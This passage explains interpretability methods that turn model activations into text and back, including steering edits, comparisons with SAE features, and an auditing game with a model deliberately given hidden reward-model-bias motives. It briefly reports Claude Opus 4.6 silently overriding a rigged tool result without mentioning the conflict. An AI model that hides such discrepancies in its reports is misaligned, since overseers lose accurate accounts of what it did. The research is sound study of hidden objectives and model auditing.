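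The auditing game shows how hard it can be to tell reading from inference. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already encoded the content of the invented documents. When it mentioned reward-model bias, that information could have come from the activation, or the activation could have conveyed only chocolate and the weights supplied the rest. Verbalizers for a later layer named particular biases but not the reward model, and an earlier study had also found features for reward-model bias only in earlier layers. This favours reading, because the layer shouldn't matter so much if the information came from the weights. The distinction matters little to an auditor, who learns the motive either way, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what one activation represents.

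Researchers can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with the related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt offered the model a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. This result is stronger evidence than the first, because the edit didn't contain the answer. Both experiments show that the descriptions capture something the model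 uses, though they have the same limits as other steering experiments.

The descriptions also take a lot of computation. Each can be up to 500 tokens long, so the method is impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, whereas an SAE can process far more text. Researchers can therefore use the two differently, for example by forming a hypothesis from the descriptions and testing it with features. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum came to 491, used a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance. The researchers confirmed this by tracing features for numbers ending in 91, which were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the feature for 92 did.

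Verbal descriptions and SAE features could also be combined to study text in capitals. A verbalizer might describe an activation as "an angry user shouting", which goes further than the label "capital letters". Researchers could replace "shouting" with "writing a heading", use a reconstructor to convert both descriptions back into activations, and see which SAE features change. If a feature for capitals stays active under both descriptions, it is more likely to represent letter case, and if it weakens when "shouting" is removed, it is more likely to represent loudness. They would then need to confirm the result on real headings and real shouting, since the reconstructor could add features it has learned to associate with angry users.
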